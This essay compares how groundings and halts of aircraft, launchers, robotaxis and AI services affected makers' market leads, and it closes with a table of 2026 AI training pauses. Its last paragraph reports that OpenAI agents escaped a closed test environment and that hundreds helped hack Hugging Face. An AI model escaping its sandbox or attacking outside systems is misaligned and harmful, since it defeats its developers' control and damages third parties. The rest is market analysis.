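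From 2019 to October 2026 the A320neo family won 5,956 net orders, of which 5,581 (94 per cent) were for the A321neo and only 371 for the standard A320neo. These figures overstate the gap between the two models because some customers converted existing A320neo orders to the larger A321neo. Because of those conversions, the net figures may also not show a few airlines' switches from the MAX 8 to the A320neo. Even so, if the grounding were the main reason for Airbus's growth, the A320neo, as the MAX 8's direct rival, would probably have won many more orders.

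The A321XLR, a longer-range version of the A321, had no competitor from Boeing. It had more than 450 orders by the summer of 2020. AirInsight blamed Boeing for spending $43 billion on share buybacks instead of filling gaps in its product line. Boeing had considered building a small wide-body for this market but decided that the A321 had already taken too many customers.

The grounding may still have helped the A321neo by delaying the MAX 10. Boeing launched the MAX 10 in 2017, but the FAA certified it only in October 2026, as CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* notes. Many engineers who would otherwise have worked on the MAX 10 were repairing the MAX 8 and MAX 9, and the FAA was unlikely to rush certification after two crashes. Some airlines might have bought the MAX 10 if it had entered service around 2020. But AirInsight thought it had less range and worse runway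 performance than the A321neo, so an earlier MAX 10 would probably have narrowed Airbus's lead in large single-aisle aircraft without closing it.

### The door plug and the production cap

Boeing had largely recovered its share of orders by 2022, and its deliveries were rising, when another accident set it back. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. The FAA grounded MAX 9s with the same panel for about three weeks. It also capped MAX production at 38 a month and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Airbus Leads 2025 Deliveries as Boeing Tops Orders for First Time*.

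A production cap limits one maker's deliveries, as a grounding does, but leaves its existing aircraft flying. The cap of 38 a month had little direct effect at first, because Boeing delivered only 265 737s in 2024, or 22 a month. Boeing had slowed its production lines to fix quality problems, and a strike stopped them altogether that autumn. eNCA's *Boeing annual orders top Airbus for first time since 2018* calls the year "strike-plagued". In 2025 Boeing delivered 447, or 37 a month, so the cap was probably holding it back by then.

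By the formula above, Boeing's shortfall in 2024 was about 295 aircraft, more than three-quarters of its 2020 shortfall. Airbus took 72 per cent of single-aisle net orders in 2024, its highest share since the MAX returned to service.

The grounding might have contributed to these problems if it led Boeing to lose experienced workers. The Conversation reported that when Boeing stopped building the MAX in January 2020, it had 12,000 people working directly on the aircraft and did not plan to lay any of them off. The large job cuts came after the pandemic began. Organisational forgetting may therefore explain some of the later poor workmanship, but the pandemic contributed at least as much to that forgetting as the grounding did.

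### Late 2026

Airbus is still well ahead in deliveries. In the first ten months of 2026 it delivered 621 aircraft to Boeing's 524, according to *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026). The gap is much smaller in single-aisle aircraft, where the A320 family had 55 per cent of deliveries, close to its 52 per cent share in 2018.

Neither company is meeting its plans comfortably. Airbus needs to deliver a record 160 aircraft in December to reach its target of 870 for the year, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Its current monthly record is 138, set in December 2019, according to Corry's *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December* (2026). Boeing has said it will miss its target of about 500 deliveries of the 737. It expects to be building 47 a month by early 2027, but a shortage of wings is slowing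 production. Even at 47 a month, it would build 564 a year, fewer than the 580 it delivered in 2018.

Boeing won 165 orders in October with no cancellations, its best October since 1997. Airbus won 202 that month, according to trend's *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt* (2026), and has won far more than Boeing over the year. Boeing's lead in 2025 now looks more like one good year than a lasting change in which company is ahead.

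### What share the grounding can explain

The next table divides Airbus's lead by the period in which it arose. The order column shows how much the A320neo's net-order lead over the MAX grew. The delivery column gives the results of the shortfall formula, rounded to the nearest five aircraft.

| Period | Growth in A320neo's order lead | Shortfall in 737 deliveries | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
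| Up to 2018 | 1,341 | – | A320neo launched before the MAX |
| 2019 | 788 | 470 | Grounding |
| 2020 | 792 | 370 | Grounding and pandemic |
| 2021–22 | 278 | 275 | MAX returns to service |
| 2023 | 806 | 135 | IndiGo's order for 500 |
| 2024 | 373 | 295 | Door plug, production cap, strike |
| 2025 to October 2026 | 406 | 165 | Boeing raises output |
| Total | 4,784 | 1,710 | |

The grounding explains between a sixth and a third of Airbus's present lead in single-aisle orders. Airbus already had 28 per cent of that lead before the grounding. Another 16 per cent arose in 2019, and almost all of that is probably due to the crashes and the grounding, since the two aircraft had been selling equally well. Adding all of the 2020 losses to the 2019 share brings the total to 33 per cent.

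These estimates leave out any later effects, such as the delay to the MAX 10. If the grounding also caused half of Airbus's gains from 2021 onwards, it would account for just over half of the lead. That assumption seems excessive given how quickly the MAX's sales recovered.

The grounding explains more of Boeing's lost deliveries. About 49 per cent of the shortfall came in 2019 and 2020. Including 2021 and 2022, when Boeing was restarting production and Chinese airlines still weren't flying the MAX, raises the figure to 65 per cent. Most of the rest came after the door-plug accident.

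These lost deliveries changed at least one ranking. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered airliner in history. A year later it led by only 183 deliveries, far fewer than Boeing lost to the grounding. Without the grounding, the 737 would almost certainly still hold the record, though perhaps not for much longer.

Airbus's lead in total backlog also grew, from about 1,600 aircraft at the end of 2018 to almost 3,000 at the end of 2020, and it was still almost 3,000 in October 2026. But this lead, too, has several causes. Boeing's slow deliveries have also kept its backlog larger than it would otherwise be, which makes its position look better than its sales alone would.

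Airbus already led Boeing in single-aisle orders, deliveries and backlog in 2018, before the grounding. But the grounding probably gave Airbus the lead in total deliveries. Boeing had planned to deliver 895 to 905 aircraft in 2019 and Airbus 880 to 890, according to Katz, so Boeing had a good chance of staying first.

Airbus was still ahead in November 2025, five years after the FAA lifted its order, but the grounding alone no longer explained its lead. Airbus delivered 193 more aircraft than Boeing in 2025. If 737 deliveries had returned to their old ratio with the A320, Boeing would have delivered about 115 more aircraft and still trailed by about 78. Much of that remaining gap comes from Boeing's other aircraft. Their deliveries fell from 226 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, and the MAX grounding had little to do with the decline.

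## Do grounded makers recover, and do rivals share the damage?

The halts of the Comet and the 737 MAX were unusually long, at 54 and 20 months. The groundings of the Lockheed Constellation, the Douglas DC-6, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 787 lasted between five weeks and about four months. Three of those four aircraft went on to sell well, but the DC-10, which had the shortest grounding, did not.

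### Two propeller airliners, each grounded in turn

The Constellation was the first widely used airliner with a pressurised cabin and could fly above most bad weather. TWA put it into service in February 1946. On 11 July that year, faulty wiring started a fire in the baggage compartment of a TWA Constellation on a training flight, and the smoke left the pilots unable to control the aircraft. Five of the six crew died. The US authorities grounded every Constellation the next day and let them fly again six weeks later, once fire detectors were available for the cargo holds.

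The Constellation's direct rival was the Douglas DC-6, a pressurised airliner of similar size. It entered service in March 1947, so Lockheed was about 13 months ahead. By the lead formula, a six-week halt could use up at most six weeks of that lead, even if Lockheed had stopped all work. An airline that wanted a Douglas aircraft at once could only have had the older, unpressurised DC-4. Lockheed built 88 of the first Constellations, 14 of them for the military, and 768 of later versions by 1958.

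A United DC-6 also caught fire, on 24 October 1947, and crashed near Bryce Canyon in Utah, killing all 52 people on board. Fuel had overflowed from a tank vent, and a nearby air intake had drawn it into the cabin heating system. After another DC-6 caught fire in November but landed safely, airlines stopped flying the type. Douglas modified the aircraft, and they returned to service after about four months.

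This time the rival had a comparable aircraft on sale, Lockheed's Constellation, which had been flying again for more than a year. Lockheed had expanded greatly during the war and could probably have built more Constellations than airlines were ordering. The DC-6 still recovered, and Douglas had built 704 of them by 1958, including military transports. Of these, 288 were the DC-6B, a longer version that entered service in 1951.

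These two cases are useful to compare because similar aircraft had similar faults within 16 months of each other. Douglas's halt was almost three times as long as Lockheed's, yet Douglas was still the leading maker of propeller airliners in the 1950s. Evidently, a rival with aircraft to sell is not enough to make a grounded maker lose its lead. However, the two groundings may have partly offset each other, since an airline worried about fires had reason to worry about both aircraft.

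### The DC-10 after Chicago

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore away from the left wing of an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died. The FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate on 6 June and restored it on 13 July, 37 days later.

McDonnell Douglas was only partly to blame. To save work, American's mechanics had been removing each engine together with the pylon that attached it to the wing, which damaged the structure. The manufacturer had advised them to take the engine off first, and the FAA later fined the airline. But the DC-10 already had a bad reputation. In 1974 a badly designed cargo door had blown out of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. The same thing had happened over Canada two years earlier, with less disastrous results.

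Several airlines turned away from the DC-10 in the following year, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. Alitalia cancelled six and ordered Boeing 747s instead, and American Airlines gave up options on three. By late spring 1980, Singapore Airlines, Air New Zealand, Thai Airways International and Philippine Airlines all planned to replace much of their DC-10 fleets with Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Turkish Airlines conceded that it could not justify buying the DC-10.

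McDonnell Douglas delivered 41 DC-10s in 1980, 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982. The 1980 figure was high compared with 1976 to 1978, when the company delivered fewer than 20 a year, but airlines had ordered most of the 1980 aircraft before the crash. In August 1983 McDonnell Douglas announced that it would end production for lack of orders. An Air Force order for 60 tankers, delivered between 1981 and 1988, helped keep the production line open until the end of the decade.

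The company's president, Sanford McDonnell, told shareholders that it had lost "at least some" sales because of the crash and its aftermath. Two more DC-10s also crashed in late 1979, though investigators blamed human error. Airlines also thought the aircraft used too much fuel, at a time when oil was expensive and a recession was beginning.

Lockheed's experience suggests that these other causes mattered a great deal. Its L-1011 was similar to the DC-10 and competed for the same customers, but no regulator had grounded it. If the grounding had been the DC-10's main problem, the L-1011 should have sold well in the early 1980s. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making it because airlines were moving to larger 747s or to new twin-engine wide-bodies that were cheaper to run. The DC-10's lost customers mostly went to Boeing and Airbus, and Lockheed gained very little.

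The damage may also have reached later products. A trade magazine from the time, quoted in The Air Current, said one of McDonnell Douglas's biggest fears was that the DC-10's reputation would hold back the company's future models. Its next wide-body, the MD-11, was essentially a longer DC-10, and it sold only 200. It is hard to tell whether airlines avoided the MD-11 because of the DC-10's history or because the company, short of money, had stretched an old design instead of producing a new one.

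### The 787's batteries

In January 2013 lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, one belonging to Japan Airlines and the other to All Nippon Airways. Nobody died. Engineers had expected such a failure about once in 10 million flight hours, but the 787 fleet had flown only 52,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 16 January and approved Boeing's modifications about three months later.

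The investigators had still not found out why the batteries failed. BOAC had taken the same risk with the Comet and lost another aircraft. But as well as guessing at the cause, Boeing put each 787 battery in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. When a battery cell failed on a parked Japan Airlines 787 a year later, the box contained the damage. A maker can therefore return safely without a full explanation if its repair works whatever the cause.

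The 787's closest competitor was the Airbus A350, which first flew in June 2013 and did not enter service until January 2015, more than three years after the 787. Airbus could offer its older A330 in the meantime, but that plane already had a long queue of customers. Boeing continued to build 787s during the grounding and delivered them afterwards, so its deliveries rose from 46 in 2012 to 65 in 2013 and 114 in 2014. Its net orders for the 787 rose from minus 12 in 2012 to 182 in 2013. In 2018, five years after the grounding, Boeing delivered 145 787s and Airbus delivered 93 A350s.

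Airbus may have won one order because of the 787's troubles. In October 2013 Japan Airlines, which had bought almost all its large jets from American companies, ordered 31 Airbus A350s. Its president said that the troubles had nothing to do with the decision, and the A350s were to replace larger Boeing 777s. Even if the troubles did influence the order, 31 aircraft was a small number compared with the more than 800 orders for the 787.

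Airbus learned from the 787's battery accidents, but they also made its own product slightly worse. It had planned to use lithium-ion main batteries in the A350, but in February 2013 it went back to an older, heavier type so that a change in the rules would not delay the aircraft.

### The Electra lost its market without a grounding

Lockheed's Electra, a four-engined turboprop, entered service in January 1959. One lost a wing over Texas that September, and another lost a wing over Indiana in March 1960, killing 97 people in total. Elwood Quesada, the head of the FAA, resisted calls to ground the Electra. He instead ordered pilots to fly it more slowly on 20 March, and lowered the speed limit further on 26 March.

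In May Lockheed announced the cause. A hard landing or another shock could weaken an engine's mounting, allowing the engine and propeller to wobble, and at high speed the wobble grew until it broke the wing. Lockheed spent $2.5 million finding the fault and $25 million strengthening the aircraft. The FAA lifted the speed limits in January 1961, after nine and a half months.

The Electra sold well at first, but airlines ordered no more after the crashes. Lockheed built 170, or 188 according to *The Jet Makers*. If the FAA had grounded the aircraft, people would probably cite the Electra as proof that groundings destroy a maker's market.

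Jets would soon have ended the Electra's sales anyway. Its advantage over older propeller aircraft was speed, which the FAA's limits took away just as jets were making even its normal speed look slow. In December 1960 Boeing launched the 727, a jet for shorter routes, with orders for 40 each from United and from Eastern Air Lines, the first airline to fly the Electra. Airlines lost interest in the Electra's basic design, but the US Navy went ahead with a patrol version, the P-3 Orion, because it valued long endurance at low altitude more than speed. Lockheed built hundreds of them.

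### Ariane and the Space Shuttle

In the early 1980s NASA sold space on its Shuttle to companies that wanted to launch communications satellites. Its main competitor was Arianespace, a French company founded in 1980 to sell launches on Europe's Ariane rocket. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months, until September 1988. One of the missions NASA cancelled would have carried communications satellites into orbit in June 1986.

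Ariane could not take over at first. On 31 May 1986 the third stage of an Ariane failed, and the rocket did not fly again until September 1987. Two American rockets, a Titan and a Delta, had failed in April and May. With another launcher already halted, these accidents left companies outside the Soviet Union and China with almost no way to launch a large satellite for part of 1986.

That August, President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites on the Shuttle, except for a few it had already committed to carry. He wanted private American companies to launch them on ordinary rockets instead. But the government had been winding down production of those rockets in favour of the Shuttle, so the companies needed time to restart it. In the following years, Arianespace took at least about half of the world's commercial launches.

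This is the clearest transfer of leadership among the cases here, and it happened even though Ariane was itself grounded for almost half of the Shuttle's halt. Satellite owners waited, as most MAX customers later did. They went to Ariane because the Shuttle was not coming back to the market. The accident led to that policy, so the halt played a part. But NASA might have won back many customers if the government had let it compete, especially since NASA had been charging them less than a launch cost.

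### How long passengers stay away

The most obvious way a crash could do a maker lasting harm is by making passengers avoid its aircraft, so that airlines earn less from it and buy something else. Barnett and LoFaso (1983) tested this with the DC-10 in *After the Crash*. They used US government figures on each airline's share of traffic to see whether airlines that flew the DC-10 had lost passengers on particular routes after the Chicago crash. After correcting for other things that could have changed the shares, they could detect no resistance to the aircraft less than a year after the accident.

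Airlines on the same route charged the same fares at the time (Zhang 2020, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*), so cheap DC-10 tickets could not have tempted nervous passengers back. This makes the result more convincing. But the method could easily have missed a small boycott. Suppose an airline carried 40 per cent of the passengers on a route, half of them on DC-10s. If 5 per cent of its DC-10 passengers had moved to other airlines, its share would have fallen only to 39 per cent. McDonnell Douglas reported in the summer of 1980 that 5 per cent of the public said they would not fly on a DC-10, so the survey and the traffic figures may both be right.

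In July 1989 another DC-10, flown by United, crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, after an engine failure disabled its controls. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, studied reservations made through travel agencies in five states. According to Zhang, they followed 14 routes for four months, centred on the date of the crash, and allowed for differences in fares. DC-10 bookings dropped substantially straight after the crash, but passengers had stopped avoiding the aircraft within six months.

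Zhang looked for the same effect before the MAX returned. In early 2020 American Airlines and Air Canada were selling tickets for MAX flights in August and September. On American's route from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport, for instance, five of the 12 daily non-stop flights were due to switch to the MAX. Zhang counted the occupied seats on the airlines' online seat maps for dates before and after the switch and found no significant sign that passengers were avoiding the MAX. This is weak evidence, because few people were booking so far ahead in the pandemic and many may not have noticed the aircraft type.

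Survey results were much gloomier. In a Bank of America poll from December 2019, only about 20 per cent of people who had heard of the MAX controversy said they would readily board the aircraft. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), Arnold Barnett, who worked on both DC-10 studies, explained why he still expected full flights. After security officers dragged a passenger off a United flight in 2017, 44 per cent of people who knew about it told pollsters they would pay 30 per cent more and change planes to avoid the airline, but United's traffic and profits then rose. Barnett also argued that airlines' pricing software would cut fares on MAX flights if people avoided them, and that passengers who had flown safely on the MAX for a cheap fare would probably do so again.

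Barnett also cited opposing evidence, Southwest Airlines' estimate that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine explosion killed a passenger in 2018. He thought the MAX was different because experts around the world would have examined it before it flew again. If he was right, a grounding may help the maker recover, because it gives passengers a reason to believe the danger has passed.

Passengers returned to the DC-10 within a year, so their avoidance of it cannot explain why airlines had almost stopped ordering it by 1982. Airline managers may have expected a longer boycott. More likely, the crash gave them another reason to avoid an aircraft they were already inclined to replace.

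### What investors expected

Share prices can show whether a rival gains or loses from an accident, because investors react within days, long before orders change. Researchers usually measure this with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between the actual and estimated movement as the effect of the event. The result is only investors' forecast, which can be wrong.

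Manufacturers at fault for a crash suffer a modest loss in share value on average. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) examined 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981 of aircraft types that were still in production. In the 19 where the manufacturer was at fault, its shares lost an average of 3.8 per cent of their value, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. That came to about $21 million per crash. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss, so investors must also have expected the manufacturer to lose business. *Market forces and aircraft safety*, a Virginia Tech thesis on three major crashes, found that the effects on the American manufacturers depended on the cause of the accident.

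However, an average over 19 crashes is a poor guide to the worst of them. Most did not lead to a grounding, and investors could not have told from the 3.8 per cent fall in 1979 that airlines were about to stop buying the DC-10.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, asked whether rivals gain. They studied airlines rather than manufacturers, using American crashes from the years 1978 to 1996. Two things can happen to an airline that was not involved in a crash. It can win passengers who switch from the airline that crashed, or it can lose passengers who have become afraid of flying altogether. To separate these, they measured how far each airline's routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed and then fitted an equation of this form:

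abnormal return = a + b × overlap

The abnormal return is the part of the share-price movement not explained by the overall market. The constant, a, is the effect on an airline with no routes in common, so a negative a means that the damage spreads. A positive b means that passengers switch. With invented values of −1 per cent for a and 4 per cent for b, an airline with no overlap would lose 1 per cent and one with an overlap of a half would gain 1 per cent. The effects would cancel out at an overlap of a quarter.

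Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects. Close competitors therefore gain more, or lose less, than distant ones. If the same is true of aircraft makers, Airbus should fare relatively well after Boeing's accidents, because the two compete for almost every large order. But the effect may differ in size, because a passenger can change airlines in minutes, while an airline may wait years for another maker's aircraft.

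Evidence on Airbus's shares in 2019 is mixed. They reached a record €114.58 on 12 March, as regulators around the world were grounding the MAX, while Boeing's fell 6 per cent that day, according to BusinessDay. But the market was rising, so the record does not prove that the grounding helped Airbus. *The 2018/19 Boeing 737 Max crashes* (Witting, 2020), an event study, reported negative reactions for manufacturers as well as airlines. But it grouped Boeing and Airbus together, so Boeing's large losses may explain the result.

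Airlines that had bought Boeing's aircraft also suffered. *Guilt through association (2021)* found that hostile social media comments significantly affected the share prices of airlines that flew only Boeings. These airlines had been counting on the MAX to cut costs.

The clearest gains for Airbus come from 2024. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight events in the first half of that year, beginning with the Alaska Airlines door plug. None of them killed anyone. These are the average abnormal returns:

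| | Three days around the event | Seven days around the event |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +2.50% | +3.64% |

After the door-plug accident alone, Boeing lost 10.95 per cent over seven days and Airbus gained 8.53 per cent. Airbus had almost no early delivery slots at the time, so investors presumably expected it to charge higher prices or win later orders.

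The averages are less reliable than they look. Three of the events fell on consecutive trading days, 7, 8 and 11 March, so the share prices of 8 March count towards all three. Cró and colleagues used statistical tests designed for overlapping events, but these do not change the averages. Embraer, a Brazilian maker of smaller jets, seems to have gained more than Airbus, although it competes with Boeing much less. Most of that gain comes from a 7.44 per cent rise around the 1 March event. The three-day window for that event includes 4 March, when American Airlines ordered 90 Embraer jets. Without the 1 March event, Embraer's average gain would be 1.8 per cent.

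Airbus therefore seems to gain when investors see a problem as Boeing's alone, as they did in 2024. The two crashes that killed 346 people were more likely than the 2024 problem to make people afraid of flying and regulators stricter with everyone. Airbus's managers apparently shared this view in 2019, when Dawn reported that the two companies rarely competed on safety because both depended on public trust.

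### The eight cases together

The last column of the next table describes the position about five years after the halt ended or, for the Electra, about five years after the speed limits ended.

| Case | Length of halt | Lead beforehand | Rival's spare capacity | Outcome after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, 1946 | 6 weeks | 13 months ahead of the DC-6 | Little, as the DC-6 was not ready | Recovered |
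| DC-6, 1947–48 | About 4 months | Later than the Constellation but competitive | Probably ample | Recovered, with Douglas leading the market |
| Comet, 1954–58 | 54 months | Perhaps 18 to 27 months on Atlantic routes | No jets until 1958, then plenty | Far behind the 707 and DC-8 |
| Electra, 1960–61 | No grounding, but 9½ months of speed limits | None over the new jets | Ample | Out of production |
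| DC-10, 1979 | 37 days | Outselling the L-1011 | Some | Almost no airline orders, and the L-1011 ending too |
| Space Shuttle, 1986–88 | 32 months | Roughly level with Ariane | None for 15 months, then some | Out of the commercial market, with Ariane leading |
| 787, 2013 | About 3 months | More than 3 years ahead of the A350 | Very little | Recovered, still ahead of the A350 |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20 | 20 months | Behind the A320neo | Almost none | Selling well again, but further behind |

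The table is only weak evidence that short halts are harmless and long ones are not. All three full recoveries are among the four shortest halts, if the Electra's speed limits count as a halt. If three recoveries fell at random among the eight cases, the chance of this would be 4 in 56, or 7 per cent. If the MAX also counts as a recovery, because its sales returned to about their old share, the chance that at least three of the four recoveries would be among the four shortest halts rises to 24 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because one could try several other explanations on the same eight cases until one happened to fit.

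These are also the cases people remember. Britain grounded the Avro Tudor in 1948 after one disappeared over the Atlantic, but the Tudor sold so badly that hardly anyone asks who took its market. Regulators grounded the MD-11 and the remaining DC-10s from late 2025 until May 2026, but neither had been in production for decades, so there were no sales to lose. A fairer test would start from a full list of groundings, including those that ended quietly, and would probably make halts look less harmful.

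The length of a halt depends partly on how serious the fault is. Lockheed could fit fire detectors in six weeks, while de Havilland had to redesign a cabin. Long halts may be followed by lasting losses because serious faults cause both.

### What goes with recovery

The three aircraft that recovered fully were the Constellation, the DC-6 and the 787, and when they returned, no maker was about to offer airlines anything clearly better. Their repairs were also quick, and the faults did not cause another crash. The Electra and the DC-10 came back just as airlines were turning to other kinds of aircraft, and the Comet 4 faced competition from the 707 within weeks. The MAX fits this pattern too. Its best-selling version could compete with the A320neo and found buyers again, but Boeing kept losing ground where the A321neo was the better aircraft.

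A product is easy to call uncompetitive after it has failed, so its competitiveness should be judged on evidence from before the halt. Such evidence exists for most of these cases. Airlines had ordered more than 800 of the 787 before its batteries failed. Boeing and Douglas had sold 283 large jets by the start of 1958, a year before the Electra entered service. McDonnell Douglas delivered few DC-10s in the three years before the Chicago crash, although 1979 was a better year.

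A rival's spare capacity does not reliably predict which maker eventually leads. Lockheed probably had room to build more Constellations in 1947, but Douglas recovered. Ariane could not fly for 15 months and still took the lead. Capacity matters more for timing, because customers who have to wait for the rival can still change their minds if the halted maker returns soon enough.

A halted maker seems most likely to suffer a lasting loss when customers are moving to a new generation of products that they will use for the next 20 years. Lasting loss is also likely when the maker, or its government, decides not to return to the market. In none of these cases was a halt of a few months enough to transfer leadership when customers still wanted the product.

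## What happened when one AI company stopped and others did not

AI has already had several halts that each affected only one company. Some, like an aircraft grounding, stopped customers from using a product already on the market, and those customers could switch to a rival the same day. Others stopped only the training of a new model. A company whose training is halted keeps selling its current models, and it loses customers only if its next model comes out too late or too weak.

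### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned most of Waymo. That month, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for rides across the city at any hour. Waymo had more experience, having offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, but Cruise had about 400 robotaxis and was expanding aggressively.

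On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not learned of the dragging at their first meeting with the company. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play officials the full video over a bad internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

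Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in every other state, although no regulator in those states had ordered it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it returned to a few cities with safety drivers at the wheel, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. GM stopped funding the service on 10 December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016.

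Waymo kept driving throughout. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 150,000 by that October. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Leadership seems to have passed from Cruise to Waymo, and the suspension clearly contributed. It took Cruise's cars off the road just after the company had won permission to expand, and it left Waymo as the only driverless taxi service in San Francisco. GM attributed its exit to the time and money Cruise still needed and to growing competition, and the suspension had made both problems worse.

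But other large companies gave up on driverless taxis without any regulator suspending them. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Ford said profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. GM might well have reached the same conclusion about Cruise, which was losing billions of dollars a year. Alphabet had more money and was willing to wait longer.

Rides diverted from Cruise also explain little of Waymo's present size. If each of Cruise's 400 robotaxis had made 20 trips a day, a generous assumption, they would have provided 56,000 rides a week, about a ninth of what Waymo provides now. Most of Waymo's lead comes from growth after 2023, much of it in other cities.

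Cruise's suspension probably turned a close race into a clear Waymo lead in 2024 and brought GM's exit forward by a year or more. That lead lasted because GM then chose not to return. The Space Shuttle's withdrawal from the commercial market had a similar effect. If GM had kept paying, Cruise might now be a smaller rival to Waymo, much as it was before the accident.

The halt is also hard to separate from Cruise's handling of the accident. The state objected partly to what the company had told officials, and a more open company might have had its permits back within months.

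### Waymo's own partial halt

On 11 November 2026 California restricted Waymo too, barring its driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Like Cruise, it went further than the order required, pausing driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

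This halt is much narrower than the one on Cruise. A week later, Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, so the company was still earning money and gaining experience. It is most likely to lose passengers on long trips, such as rides to an airport, and many of them will take a taxi with a human driver. A driverless competitor can win them only if it offers freeway rides in the same places. The halt is less than four weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether any rival has gained from it.

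### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It reopened the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a 2023 paper by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, examined what people did in the meantime. It compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Internet searches and traffic data also showed a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around blocks, such as Tor, which hides a user's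 location.

The fall in output is less certain than the evasion of the block. The same economists later studied a larger sample of more than 36,000 people in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced programmers became less productive only at routine tasks.

Neither paper measured how many people switched to another chatbot, but users had few alternatives. Google's Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023. Microsoft's Bing was available in Italy, but it ran on an OpenAI model, so OpenAI could benefit even when ChatGPT users switched to Bing. A year later, ChatGPT was still the world's most popular chatbot.

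Users in Italy could get around the block on ChatGPT with software that made them appear to be in France, whereas an airline cannot secretly fly a grounded aircraft. Users who evade a block stay with the halted company, so a block diverts fewer customers to rivals than a grounding of the same length would. Italy's block was also short and covered only one country, so it is weak evidence of what a long or worldwide halt would do.

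### When the US government stopped buying

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. This made Claude the first frontier model authorised for use on the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic insisted that the government not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

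The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, though those that needed time to replace them had up to six months. The Pentagon also moved to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which threatened the company's sales to defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued.

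The halt applied to one group of customers, and some of them switched to rivals almost at once. But the order also brought Anthropic publicity, and in the following days Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Those new users had seen Anthropic lose government business over a principle, so they had no reason to think worse of its product. A company halted because of a dangerous fault would be unlikely to get the same response.

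Share prices cannot show how much investors expected the order to cost Anthropic, because the company was still private. The shares of Amazon and Google, which owned stakes in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, are a poor substitute. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, far too little to affect companies of that size, and both could sell the same computing power to other customers.

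Anthropic kept growing after the order. Its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The whole Pentagon contract would have been 0.25 per cent of that.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers first pretrain a frontier model to predict vast amounts of text and other data. They later use reinforcement learning, which improves the model through trial and error by rewarding it when it completes a task. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of this work twice in 2026.

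| Company and date | Length | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests and existing products |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some security tests | Other training and existing products |
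| OpenAI, after an incident on 20 September | At most 11 days | Training of its most capable models | Existing products |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and existing products |

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Thousands of them broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds helped hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and shut the agents down, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

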